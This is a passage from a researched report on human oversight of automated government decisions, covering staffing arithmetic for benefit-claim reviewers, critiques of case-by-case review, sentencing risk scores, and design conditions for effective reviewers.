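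Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to cause most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That reasoning is weaker for public agencies. A bank that wrongly refuses customers loses them to a competitor, but a claimant cannot take a refused claim to a rival welfare office. The agency faces consequences for the error mainly if the claimant appeals or the error becomes a scandal.

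### Why one overseer might replace many caseworkers

Tawil also gives an example of the opposite outcome. A shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and keeps one employee to watch them. Oversight is now the only job at the checkout, and three jobs have gone. Tawil expects this where demand is fairly fixed, as it is for groceries, since shoppers do not buy more when a checkout is cheaper to run.

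When the Dutch student grants agency automated its decisions, its hundreds of case managers disappeared, and an official saw a file only if the student objected. The agency did this with the computers of the 1980s and 1990s, so staff savings do not depend on advanced AI. Salaries are the main cost that automating a decision can cut, and hiring a reviewer for each decision would put some of that cost back.

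Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They think requiring a person to approve every decision removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses out to a less safe one that has no such person. The control work they expect to grow is mostly monitoring and auditing, which cover many decisions at once. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect a "shrinking, over-leveraged layer of humans" to answer for what machines produce. Some of those who argue most strongly that oversight will be scarce therefore do not expect every case to have a human reviewer.

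Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes the argument for fewer overseers to its limit. Restrepo assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computers' ability to do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and assumes that computing power grows without bound. The model divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand or become extremely expensive if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay fixed without holding growth back. Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work.

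The proof applies to an economy in which machines make all the decisions and people specialise in checking them. The number of decisions would grow with computing power, but the number of checks would be limited by the number of people. If growth depended on those checks, spending all the new computing power on more decisions would be wasteful, so some of it would go to checking instead. The reason to automate checking would become stronger as human checks became scarcer.

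Restrepo and Catalini's group therefore disagree about whether any amount of spending would let computers verify well, and economics alone doesn't settle the question. Restrepo assumes that computers can verify well, and argues that computing power could make up for whatever a machine lacks. Catalini and colleagues doubt that verification can keep up, because the checking systems may fail on the same cases as the systems they check.

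Restrepo suggests that people might keep supplementary work, possibly including judicial work, but lists decision making and policing as likely bottlenecks. An official who hears benefit appeals seems closer to a judge, while the work of one who approves claims all day seems closer to decision making. But even a judge's pay could not rise above what it would cost to have a computer do the job. Labour's share of national income would fall towards zero, although workers as a group would still earn more than before AGI.

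Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, draws a similar conclusion from history. Land was once the scarce factor of production, and labour took its place in the industrial age. Korinek writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that under AGI there is "no reason for labor to continue to play such a special role".

Korinek is more cautious about legal decisions, saying in UVA Today's *Could the Rapid Progression of AI Make Our Jobs Expendable* that AI can acquire the ability to evaluate complex legal situations as judges do, but that society would not hand over those tasks completely in the near term. Korinek expected a gradual change in which people come to trust an assistant that is very good at its job and accept more and more of its output. An agency where this happened would keep its reviewers for a while, but each review would get shorter.

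The best reason to expect people to remain involved in these decisions may be moral. Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, notes that many people think a human ought to pass sentence on another human, however well a machine could do it. Some of them think only a person can bear responsibility for the result. Susskind argues that this belief will survive better machines only if it has nothing to do with outcomes. Anyone who wants a human judge partly because humans judge better may change their mind once the machine clearly judges better. People probably support human decisions on benefits for both kinds of reason. Even if they continue to want a human involved, having an official hear appeals might satisfy them, and an agency needs far fewer appeals officials than caseworkers.

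These arguments are mostly about the long run, and the camps disagree less about the short run. Tawil reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. But in Tawil's account, this alarmed camp also expects employers to use teams of people to direct AI systems and verify their output, especially in high-stakes fields such as law and medicine. The camps then disagree about how large those teams would be compared with the workforce they replace.

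### A formula for hours of oversight

The hours of oversight work that an agency needs in a year are

H = N(r·t + e·u) + F

where:

- N is the number of decisions;
- r is the share of decisions that a person reviews, and t is the hours each review takes;
- e is the share that people later contest, and u is the hours it takes to resolve each dispute;
- F is the fixed hours of audit and governance, which stay the same however many decisions the system makes.

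An economist who expects oversight work to grow is predicting a large N, a long t or a high F. One who expects it to shrink is predicting that r and t will fall while N stays about the same.

The formula is a shorter version of one in *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), which was built for the reviews that companies carry out before they buy or launch software. Canale adds up the human hours spent on difficult cases, routine checks, corrections and upkeep, wherever in the process they occur. Counting hours wherever they occur is important for government, because an agency that stops checking claims and leaves a tribunal to find the mistakes has moved some of the work without removing it.

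Suppose a benefits agency receives one million claims a year and a caseworker spends 30 minutes on each. That takes 500,000 hours, or about 312 staff working 1,600 hours a year. If software made the decisions and a person spent three minutes checking each one, the checks would take 50,000 hours, or about 31 staff. If claimants contested 5% of the decisions and each dispute took two hours, the agency would need another 100,000 hours, or about 62 staff. Checks and disputes together would need about 94 staff, compared with the 312 who previously decided claims, not counting any audit or governance work.

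Disputes take twice as many hours as checks in this example, even though only one decision in 20 leads to a dispute. Much of the oversight work at such an agency could therefore consist of handling disputes after decisions are made.

The example also overstates how much oversight work automation creates, because claimants disputed caseworkers' decisions too. If they contested 5% of those decisions and each dispute took the same staff time, the agency had 375 staff before it automated, including 62 who already handled disputes. The only new posts are the 31 reviewers, who replace a tenth of the caseworkers. Disputes add jobs only if automation makes them more common or harder to resolve.

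### When oversight would restore the lost posts

Oversight creates enough work to replace all 312 caseworker jobs when H reaches the original 500,000 hours. If all the disputes count as new work and F is zero, reaching that total would require spending 24 minutes checking each of the one million claims. If the disputes count as old work instead, each check would have to take the full 30 minutes.

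A reviewer who needs 24 minutes to check a 30-minute decision is more or less making the decision again. Tawil notes that checking AI's work is often not very different from doing the work by hand, and this might well be true of a drafted decision on a complicated claim. An agency would then save very little, so it would have a reason to automate only if the software made decisions better or faster for claimants.

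The other way to restore the posts is to make more decisions. With three-minute checks and the same rate of disputes, the agency would have to make about 3.3 million decisions a year. The table gives the approximate number of oversight staff for other combinations, again with F at zero.

| Minutes per check | 1 million decisions | 2 million decisions | 4 million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94 | 188 | 375 |
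| 6 | 125 | 250 | 500 |
| 12 | 188 | 375 | 750 |
| 24 | 312 | 625 | 1,250 |

A threefold increase in claims is unlikely. The number of people who claim child benefit depends on how many children are born and who is eligible, and hardly at all on what a decision costs the agency. Tawil cites David Autor's view that demand for healthcare, education and computer code is almost limitless, and contrasts these with farming, where productivity grew so much faster than demand that employment collapsed. Demand for benefit decisions seems closer to demand for farm products.

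Screening is different, because an agency chooses how often to do it. Suppose an agency has one million continuing claimants and uses a cheap fraud model to rescreen all of them every month, for a total of 12 million assessments a year. A three-minute check of each would take 375 staff, which few agencies would pay for. But if the model flagged 2% of the assessments and an official spent half an hour on each flag, the agency would need 75 investigators. Nobody could have screened so many people by hand, so automation would have created these jobs. This is probably the most realistic way for oversight work to grow in government, although claimants may not welcome it.

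More decisions do not produce more reviewers unless somebody pays for them. Gan models what happens when output grows but the number of people able to check it does not. If machines can check a share m of the output, the share that gets a check is

m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human checking work needed)

up to a maximum of 100%. In Gan's example, machines can check 20% of the output and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If output doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 40%. An agency on a fixed budget could easily end up here, with N rising, r falling and H staying where it was.

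Reviewers can also keep up by doing less on each review. Gan studied ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers assess submitted papers. The number of reviews per paper has stayed at about four since 2021 even as submissions grew, but reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers report less confidence. The number of reviews can therefore hold steady while the reviews themselves change, though these figures do not establish the cause.

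### Difficult cases and fixed costs

An average time per check can be misleading because agencies usually let software handle routine cases and give people the exceptions. Canale shows that if people keep 20% of the cases, and those cases already took twice as long as average, people still work 40% of the original hours. If each exception then takes 50% longer than before, they work 60%.

At the benefits agency, exceptions would therefore still take 200,000 to 300,000 hours of work, or about 125 to 188 staff, even though software decides 80% of the claims. An exception could well take longer than before if the official has to work out both the right answer and why the software failed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Bainbridge's related 1983 argument that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and erodes the skills they need for them, because they no longer practise.

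Canale calculated staffing for an organisation with 140 review staff under four sets of assumptions. The software handled the same cases in all four, and people kept exceptions that had taken up 47% of the original hours. The organisation needed:

- about 44 staff if exceptions took half as long as before and routine cases needed only a light check;
- between 85 and 89 if exceptions took as long as before and the system needed some upkeep;
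- about 169, more than it started with, if exceptions took 50% longer, routine checks were heavier, and corrections and upkeep increased.

Canale assumed these figures and did not measure them, so they are weak evidence of which result is likely. They do show that it is a mistake, though a common one, to infer how much staff time software saves from the share of cases it handles, because software that handles 80% of cases might not save any.

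Fixed upkeep matters most to small agencies. In another of Canale's examples, one team runs two kinds of review on the same platform, and each needs 66 hours of upkeep a month. Automation cuts human work from 2,280 hours to 820 for the review with 95 cases a month, but raises it from 120 hours to 174 for the one with five.

Many councils are closer to the small case. A council with 10,000 claims a year needs 5,000 hours to decide them by hand at 30 minutes each. Checking each automated decision for three minutes and handling disputes over 5% of them would take 1,500 hours. If testing, auditing and documenting the system took more than 3,500 hours a year, the equivalent of just over two full-time posts, automation would increase the council's total work. Councils could avoid this by sharing a system and its audits, which would also remove many of the extra posts.

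For a large agency, F cannot plausibly make up the difference. The agency with one million claims would need about 219 auditors, testers and lawyers for a single system for oversight to employ as many people as deciding claims once did. F might still grow across government, because every new system needs its own assessment, even if it makes few decisions.

### A larger share of the work and a larger number of jobs

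Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a rising percentage of jobs will be in AI control, which can happen even if total employment falls. Suppose the benefits agency started with 312 caseworkers and 62 people handling disputes, and ended with 31 reviewers and the same 62 people handling disputes. Oversight would grow from 17% of the jobs to all of them, and the number of oversight jobs would rise by half, but total employment would fall by three quarters.

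In Gan's model, oversight's share of human work can rise even if nobody does any more oversight. Gan separates execution, which means producing a first version of the output, from evaluation, which means judging whether it is right. Some evaluation stays human in the model because people do not fully delegate certification and responsibility. In Gan's illustration, an occupation consists of 60% execution and 40% evaluation, and people do all of the execution and half of the evaluation, which makes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 units of human work. If software then halved the human part of execution, human work would fall to 0.5 units. Evaluation would rise from 25% to 40% of that work, although people would still do only 0.2 units of it.

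The human share of work can also fall while the number of human jobs holds steady. Nottingham, writing on Substack, imagines an economy with the equivalent of a trillion workers, in which all the humans manage, oversee or monitor. Today's roughly four billion human jobs would be 0.4% of that total. This would require an enormous increase in work, which seems unlikely at a benefits agency.

Higher pay would not make up for the lost jobs either. If the 94 overseers in the original example earned 39% more than the caseworkers did, matching the rise in accounting clerks' wages, their total pay would equal that of about 130 caseworkers. Individual overseers might earn more, but the agency would still spend far less on labour.

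Employment data for the wider economy do not yet show whether automation creates or removes oversight work. Gan scored all 19,265 task descriptions in O*NET, an American database of occupations, by how far they involve execution. White-collar employment has grown more slowly in execution-heavy occupations in every period since 2012. That is consistent with a shift toward evaluation, but the gap did not widen detectably after 2022, when generative AI spread. The estimated effect also shrinks by about four fifths when Gan compares occupations within the same broad family. Something other than recent AI probably explains most of the gap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* likewise describes the move from producing work to judging it as the direction suggested by experiments and early adopters, not as a fact about the labour market today.

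### Which quantities the two sides dispute

Those who expect automation to create oversight work and those who expect it to remove that work disagree least about disputed decisions. But some people who are wrongly refused do not appeal, so an agency with bad software and a daunting appeal form could send very few decisions to human review and need few staff. A small oversight workforce is therefore weak evidence that the software works well.

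Researchers differ more about the supply of good reviewers. Catalini and colleagues think automation will make reviewers scarcer by removing the junior work through which people learn what a correct result looks like. In Gan's model, which has the same mechanism, cutting entry-level posts does not affect the number of senior evaluators until the missing recruits would have reached that level. The number then declines for years. An agency could use former caseworkers to review its new system's decisions for a decade before discovering that it cannot replace them.

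There is little evidence for this mechanism so far. A payroll study that Gan cites found a 16% relative fall in employment after late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Gan's own test of entry-age employment found no effect, though it could not observe hiring. Nobody has yet tested the delayed loss of evaluators. If the mechanism is real, it supports higher pay for experienced reviewers and longer reviews by inexperienced ones, but it does not by itself create more posts.

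The main disagreement is about what share of decisions people will check and how long each check will take. Those who expect verification to be scarce think that a proper check will always take a person substantial time. Those who expect few overseers think that agencies will check fewer decisions as software improves, or will have other software do the checking. A law can require human involvement in every decision, but an agency can still save money by letting each check shrink to a few seconds.

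An agency would want to cut r as its software improves, because each error caught would cost more to find. Suppose a three-minute check costs £1.50 in wages and reviewers catch half of the errors they see. The agency pays £300 for each error it catches if 1% of decisions are wrong, and £3,000 if 0.1% are wrong. At some point it could help more claimants by spending the money on appeals or better software. £3,000 would be worth paying to catch a wrongful detention but not a small overpayment, so r should probably stay much higher in some services than in others.

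The result is just as sensitive to the assumption that reviewers catch half of the errors. If they caught only one in 20, the agency would pay £3,000 for each error caught, even with software that is wrong 1% of the time. It would employ as many reviewers as before, but they would prevent very little harm.

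## The case against relying on case-by-case review

Ben Green argues that the reviewers governments already rely on prevent little harm, and that requiring them does harm by making bad software look safe. His argument covers only a person's judgement on a single output, such as a judge's choice to follow or reject a recommendation to release a defendant. It does not apply to audits or to public votes on whether to use the software at all, both of which he favours.

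### An untested assumption

Legislators usually defend human review by appealing to rights and dignity. Green found that their policies rarely cite evidence that people can review decisions effectively, and that those discussing the evidence mostly warn that officials rely too much on software.

Green then compares the requirements with research on how people use automated advice. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions don't cover most of the tools that have angered the public, because an official already makes the final decision. A right to human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and can manage the effort, and by then they have already lost the benefit or spent time in custody. Letting officials override the software doesn't help if they do so in the wrong cases, and most of the studies Green gathered suggest they do. Rules on "meaningful" review require officials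 to understand the system and weigh all the evidence. But in experiments, automation bias persisted despite training, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

Green argues that if reviewers can't provide this protection, requiring review mainly lets agencies use tools they could not otherwise defend. An agency that trusts a tool only if staff frequently override it should improve the tool or stop using it. Green cites Austria's employment service, which praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for sorting job seekers. But when critics attacked the algorithm, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff would review.

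AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan for software that would read hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommend a ruling on each unemployment claim. A human referee would sign or revise the ruling, and the state hoped to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. Nobody can read the transcript of a long hearing in five minutes, so a referee working at that speed would mostly judge whether the ruling sounded right. If the referee revised it, the agency would investigate the discrepancy, which might discourage a busy referee from disagreeing.

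### Why watching a machine is difficult

Researchers on industrial automation knew about this problem decades before the GDPR or the AI Act. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes it mainly in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators to do whatever couldn't be automated and monitor the rest.

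Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log is a common remedy, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators' skills also fade without practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators intervene least. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or time on a simulator. A benefits agency could similarly have reviewers decide some claims from scratch.

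The most basic problem with case-by-case review is that organisations often install a computer because it decides better than people do. If people weren't good enough at making the decisions, it's hard to see how they could identify the computer's bad ones. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task".

Some of Bainbridge's argument applies less to public agencies. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a claimant's file doesn't change while the reviewer reads it. Software that is better than caseworkers on average can also have the wrong address for someone, which an official can discover with a phone call. The argument is strongest against a reviewer who has to second-guess the software's prediction using the same data, and much weaker against one who can find out new facts.

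### Risk scores in sentencing

The Indiana and Wisconsin rulings that accepted risk scores in sentencing show what Green means by legitimising a flawed tool. In *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court reasoned that the scores were not intended to replace the judge's decision, and trusted trial judges to give them "appropriate weight".

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin reached a similar result in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied, though he admitted lesser offences. The sentencing judge saw his COMPAS score. Loomis objected that the method was secret and that the score drew on data about groups rather than about him. The court replied that COMPAS used only public data and Loomis's own answers, which he could deny or explain.

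The court did restrict how judges use the score. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, they may use it to find prison-bound offenders suitable for alternatives, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of probation, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* lists the warnings officials must attach to the score: the method is proprietary, nobody had validated it in Wisconsin, and some studies raise the question of whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high risk.

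These limits are hard to apply. A judge may use a low score to keep one defendant out of prison, but a high score may then be why another goes to prison. The law professor Christopher Slobogin made a similar point in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, saying a high score would make a lenient sentence much less likely whatever the court's instructions.

Green's objection is more basic. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it may only support decisions judges would have made anyway, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. This is a fair criticism of the court's reasoning on the sentence, but less so of the whole ruling, which let scores affect diversion and probation. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was accurate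 and fair enough to influence a sentence at all. Because judges kept their discretion, the court could approve the tool without settling that question.

### Who takes the blame

Human review can also shift responsibility from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

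Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A filter that had been causing trouble for weeks clogged, and a relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. A reading from another tank misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but argues that the coverage neglected the managers who had cut corners on maintenance and the designers of the control room.

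Green describes a similar reaction in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they put such a tool into use.

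The Detroit case fits Elish's concept less well than Three Mile Island does, since nothing forced the detective to rely on the match. Green still thinks operators can be responsible, depending on whether it was reasonable to expect them to do the job. These cases show how blame can shift, but not how often it does.

The pattern suggests that some review jobs might survive even if the reviewers catch few errors, because agencies may want someone to be responsible when something goes wrong.

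### The argument for removing reviewers

Some legal scholars conclude from similar evidence that the human reviewer should sometimes be removed. Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) that people should be able to demand automated decisions where software performs better, and that the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention. Aviation already has a rule of this kind, which allows aircraft to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

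Lobel complains that critics judge software only by its failures instead of comparing it with the people it would replace. It is reasonable to ask for that comparison, but it is easier to make in aviation, where everyone agrees on what a collision is, than in sentencing, where people disagree about what a good decision would be.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues that more procedure doesn't always improve government decisions, because a reviewer can turn right decisions into wrong ones. Huq calls review "undue process" when this happens often enough.

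A little arithmetic shows when that would happen. Let e be the share of automated decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. Review increases the total number of errors if

f(1 − e) > c·e

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% wrong. Reviewers who correct half of the 500 errors fix 250. But if they also wrongly change 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 285 errors, and the total rises to 535. To reduce the total, they would have to wrongly change fewer than about 2.6% of the correct decisions. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, that limit would fall to about 0.5%, so reviewers who reduce errors with poor software could increase them with better software.

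Huq cites two studies in which probation officers' overrides made risk predictions less accurate. The US federal sentencing guidelines worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, after which differences between judges grew sharply. This is weaker evidence, because sentences can become less consistent without becoming less just.

The inequality gives all errors equal weight, but a wrongful refusal may matter far more than a wrongful payment. An agency could therefore review only refusals. Huq considers this using the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the error.

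Huq doubts that a right to human review would reliably help people like Taylor. The people who appeal may be wealthier or better informed, some of them won't deserve the benefit, and officials can't easily tell who is honest. Correcting one case at a time also leaves the faulty data in place. Huq adds that where the law has a fixed list of relevant facts, anything else a claimant tells an official is irrelevant. But this last point doesn't answer Taylor's complaint, because a fixed rule still gives the wrong result when one of the facts is false.

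Huq also does not accept that human decisions are necessarily more dignified. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a hurried official judge their life, and might prefer a machine. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that arguments from human failings overlook the emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. Governments side with them, at least on paper. *The right to human decision* lists China, the EU, the US and the African Union among those that have endorsed such a right.

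Instead, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one made by a system that uses sound data, meets industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. Huq would not use machines where there is too little data, where no measurable outcome captures what matters, or where the decision is partly ethical. Those limits reflect the predictive tools of 2020. Language models can now read a claimant's explanation, so it is less clear which decisions software cannot make.

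### Written justification and public approval

Green proposes institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify a system before using it and then get public approval. Green rejects simply removing people and letting algorithms run alone.

The agency must first show in its written report that software belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be banned however accurate the software was, and Green includes police facial recognition among them. For other uses, whether software belongs depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Trustworthy software has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and is open to inspection, and the standard is higher where errors do more harm.

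| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide, with software only where research shows it helps | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Software decides mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with software only where research shows it helps |

If people and software will work together, the report must also include evidence that the combination works. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the officials who would use the tool. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring the tool's use, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

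The report then goes to the public. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires a city department to report on any surveillance technology it wants to use. The city council discusses the report in an open meeting and approves or rejects the proposal. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, take comments and explain how they responded, as American agencies already do for new regulations.

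Green therefore disagrees with Huq less than the rejection of autonomous algorithms suggests. Both would let good software make decisions that need little discretion, but not ethical judgements. They disagree mainly about what to do with a bad tool. Green would keep it out of use until it passed the tests and have people decide in the meantime. Huq would focus on repairing it, since people might make even more mistakes. Lobel goes further than either and would make automation a duty once software does better than people.

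They would also give the public different amounts of power. Huq recounts how, in 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to give up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to relying on human judgment, which found far fewer of these pipes. Green's process could produce the same result, because voters can reject an accurate tool as easily as a bad one.

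### Whether weak review is worthless

Green's evidence shows that agencies shouldn't assume review works, but not that review never helps. Green cites one exception, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many erroneous scores. Much of the other evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer often has no more information than the software. In Taylor's case, by contrast, an official could check a fact. That kind of review probably deserves more confidence than Green's general conclusion suggests.

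Newer tools may not make review easier. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. Spatola would keep reviewers but test whether they can spot failures after long exposure to a system. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) advises against carelessly adding a person to make up for an algorithm's failings.

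Audits also serve a different purpose from case reviews, which is to measure the error rate rather than to correct individual decisions. If 1% of the benefits agency's one million automated decisions a year were wrong, auditors would have to decide a random sample of about 9,500 claims again to measure that rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. At 30 minutes each, this would take about 4,750 hours, or a year's work for three staff, and would find about 95 wrong decisions. The 31 reviewers who spend three minutes on every claim would correct about 500 even if they caught only one error in 20, provided they didn't change any correct decisions to wrong ones.

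If the errors are scattered, even poor reviewers directly help more people than auditors do. But if thousands of errors share a cause, such as a misread income field, the auditors could trace it and the agency could reopen every affected claim. The auditors would also learn how often the software is wrong, which the agency needs to know before it can judge whether its reviewers are any good.

### Who would do institutional oversight

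Green expects agencies to write the reports, developers and governments to run the experiments, and the public or an elected body to give approval, but doesn't estimate how many people this would take. Many agencies would struggle, judging by NASA's unfinished monitoring plan and New York's unmonitored AI policy.

The number of tools makes this harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) notes that by 2024, 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available. It also says too many state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits without asking whether to use it, which is the first step in Green's process.

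Under a strict version of Green's rule, a shortage of auditors would delay new systems rather than let untested ones through. The delay would protect people from bad software but also deny them good software. A small council without a statistician might simply sign the supplier's own report, so the uncritical approval would come from the council instead of the caseworker. Sharing auditors between councils would reduce this risk. Green offers precedents for public approval but, in a gap similar to the one Green criticizes in human review, no evidence that it stops bad systems more often than good ones.

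Green's approach would create jobs for people who validate models, run experiments with staff, re-decide samples of claims, analyse overrides, and write and defend the justifications. Councils would need advisers who could challenge what agencies told them. Most of this work is needed for each system and does not grow with the number of cases. If the benefits agency replaced its 31 reviewers with three sample auditors and, say, five people to test and document the system, it would have eight oversight posts, about a quarter as many as before.

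Former caseworkers could fill the sample-auditing jobs, because the work is deciding claims properly, but most would need substantial retraining to validate a model. If an agency failed to justify its software, caseworkers would keep their jobs, so Green's approach might protect more employment by blocking automation than by creating oversight work.

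## The case for review that is designed to work

Green treats hurried review, like the kind planned in Nevada, as a reason to rely less on checking individual cases. Other researchers blame reviewers' working conditions and think agencies could get much better results by changing them. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, applies this argument to American fraud detection. Ugale argues that examiners who rely too heavily on a risk score are behaving predictably, so agencies should plan their pilots and audits around how people actually use the tool.

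### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. In their account, an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective, and meeting all four is enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the reviewer can change the outcome. A benefits reviewer needs a way to stop a refusal before the letter goes out, and a payment system that acts on the correction. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores what the reviewer does. The EDPS cites the example of England's exams regulator, which in 2020 used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group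 had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to tell that something is wrong and what would fix it. The benefits reviewer needs the claimant's documents as well as the score, and some idea of which facts the software cannot take into account.

Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can take this ability away. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each claim sees about 160 in an eight-hour day. If 1% are wrong, one or two need correcting, and it is hard to stay alert for them.

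Someone with fitting intentions wants to prevent harm and gives other interests their proper weight. A reviewer who overrides the software only to refuse people from a group they dislike may meet the other three conditions and still make decisions worse. Employers can also create bad intentions. If managers judge reviewers on how fast they clear the backlog, stopping a doubtful refusal counts against them. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals, in which overseers of hiring and lending software were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

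Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. An agency that gives reviewers no real power or information therefore can't fairly blame them when the system fails, which is close to Elish's complaint about moral crumple zones. People in this position seem to sense that they are less responsible. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. This finding is about how responsible people felt and doesn't show how many errors they would catch.

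The four conditions are more useful for diagnosing a bad job than for certifying a good one. A reviewer needs "sufficient" knowledge, and if they miss an error, we can always conclude that their knowledge was insufficient. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that different settings need different amounts of power and knowledge. That is reasonable, but it means an agency has to measure what its reviewers do to establish that they are effective, because their job descriptions can't show this.

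### Deciding first, explanations and forced reflection

A reviewer who sees a high risk score before opening the file may notice mainly the facts that fit it, which psychologists call anchoring. The obvious remedy is to show the software's answer only after the reviewer has decided. The EDPS says that some radiology departments encourage this and that it can reduce automation bias, but it gives no figure for the effect.

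When reviewers decide before seeing the software's output, the agency can also get direct evidence of the software's harmful influence, which an override rate can't provide. For example, a reviewer might correctly approve a claim, then switch to a refusal after seeing that the software had mistakenly refused it.

The drawback is that the benefits agency with one million claims would need the same 312 caseworkers as before if they decided every claim before seeing the software's figure. A version that needs fewer staff might ask the reviewer to commit to one important fact, such as the household's income, before the figure appears. This would catch a misread payslip but not a misapplied rule.

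Explanations are supposed to help the reviewer see why the software reached its answer, but the evidence on them is mixed. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with machine-learning recommendations. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. But the EDPS cites 2023 research in which explanations reduced overreliance, most plausibly when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from being right.

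Both results involve simple explanations, so simplicity can't separate the good ones from the bad. A more likely difference is whether the explanation gives the reviewer something to check. A caseworker who reads "Refused because declared income was £400 below the employer's figure for March" knows which two documents to compare, while "Refused because the income pattern is unusual" sounds reasonable but gives them nothing to look up. The EDPS notes that many scholars would go further and, for high-stakes decisions, use only models whose workings people can follow, such as decision trees.

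Other designs make the reviewer pause. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people had to spend some time thinking about a case before giving a final answer. The delay partly countered the anchoring effect, but it also made people less willing to accept the system. An agency that chooses an interface by asking staff which they prefer may therefore reject the more effective one.

The EDPS also suggests "awareness checkpoints", short questions or simulated anomalies that appear during the work. A question about the case being reviewed ("which document shows the tenancy start date?") is probably more useful than a general reminder to be careful, since a reviewer can dismiss the reminder without opening the file.

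### Planted errors and minimum times

Airport security has a more direct way to check whether screeners are paying attention. Threat Image Projection software inserts pictures of fictional weapons and bombs into X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed the item. The EDPS recommends this method to keep reviewers engaged when real errors are rare. It explains how the method should work but doesn't report a measured improvement.

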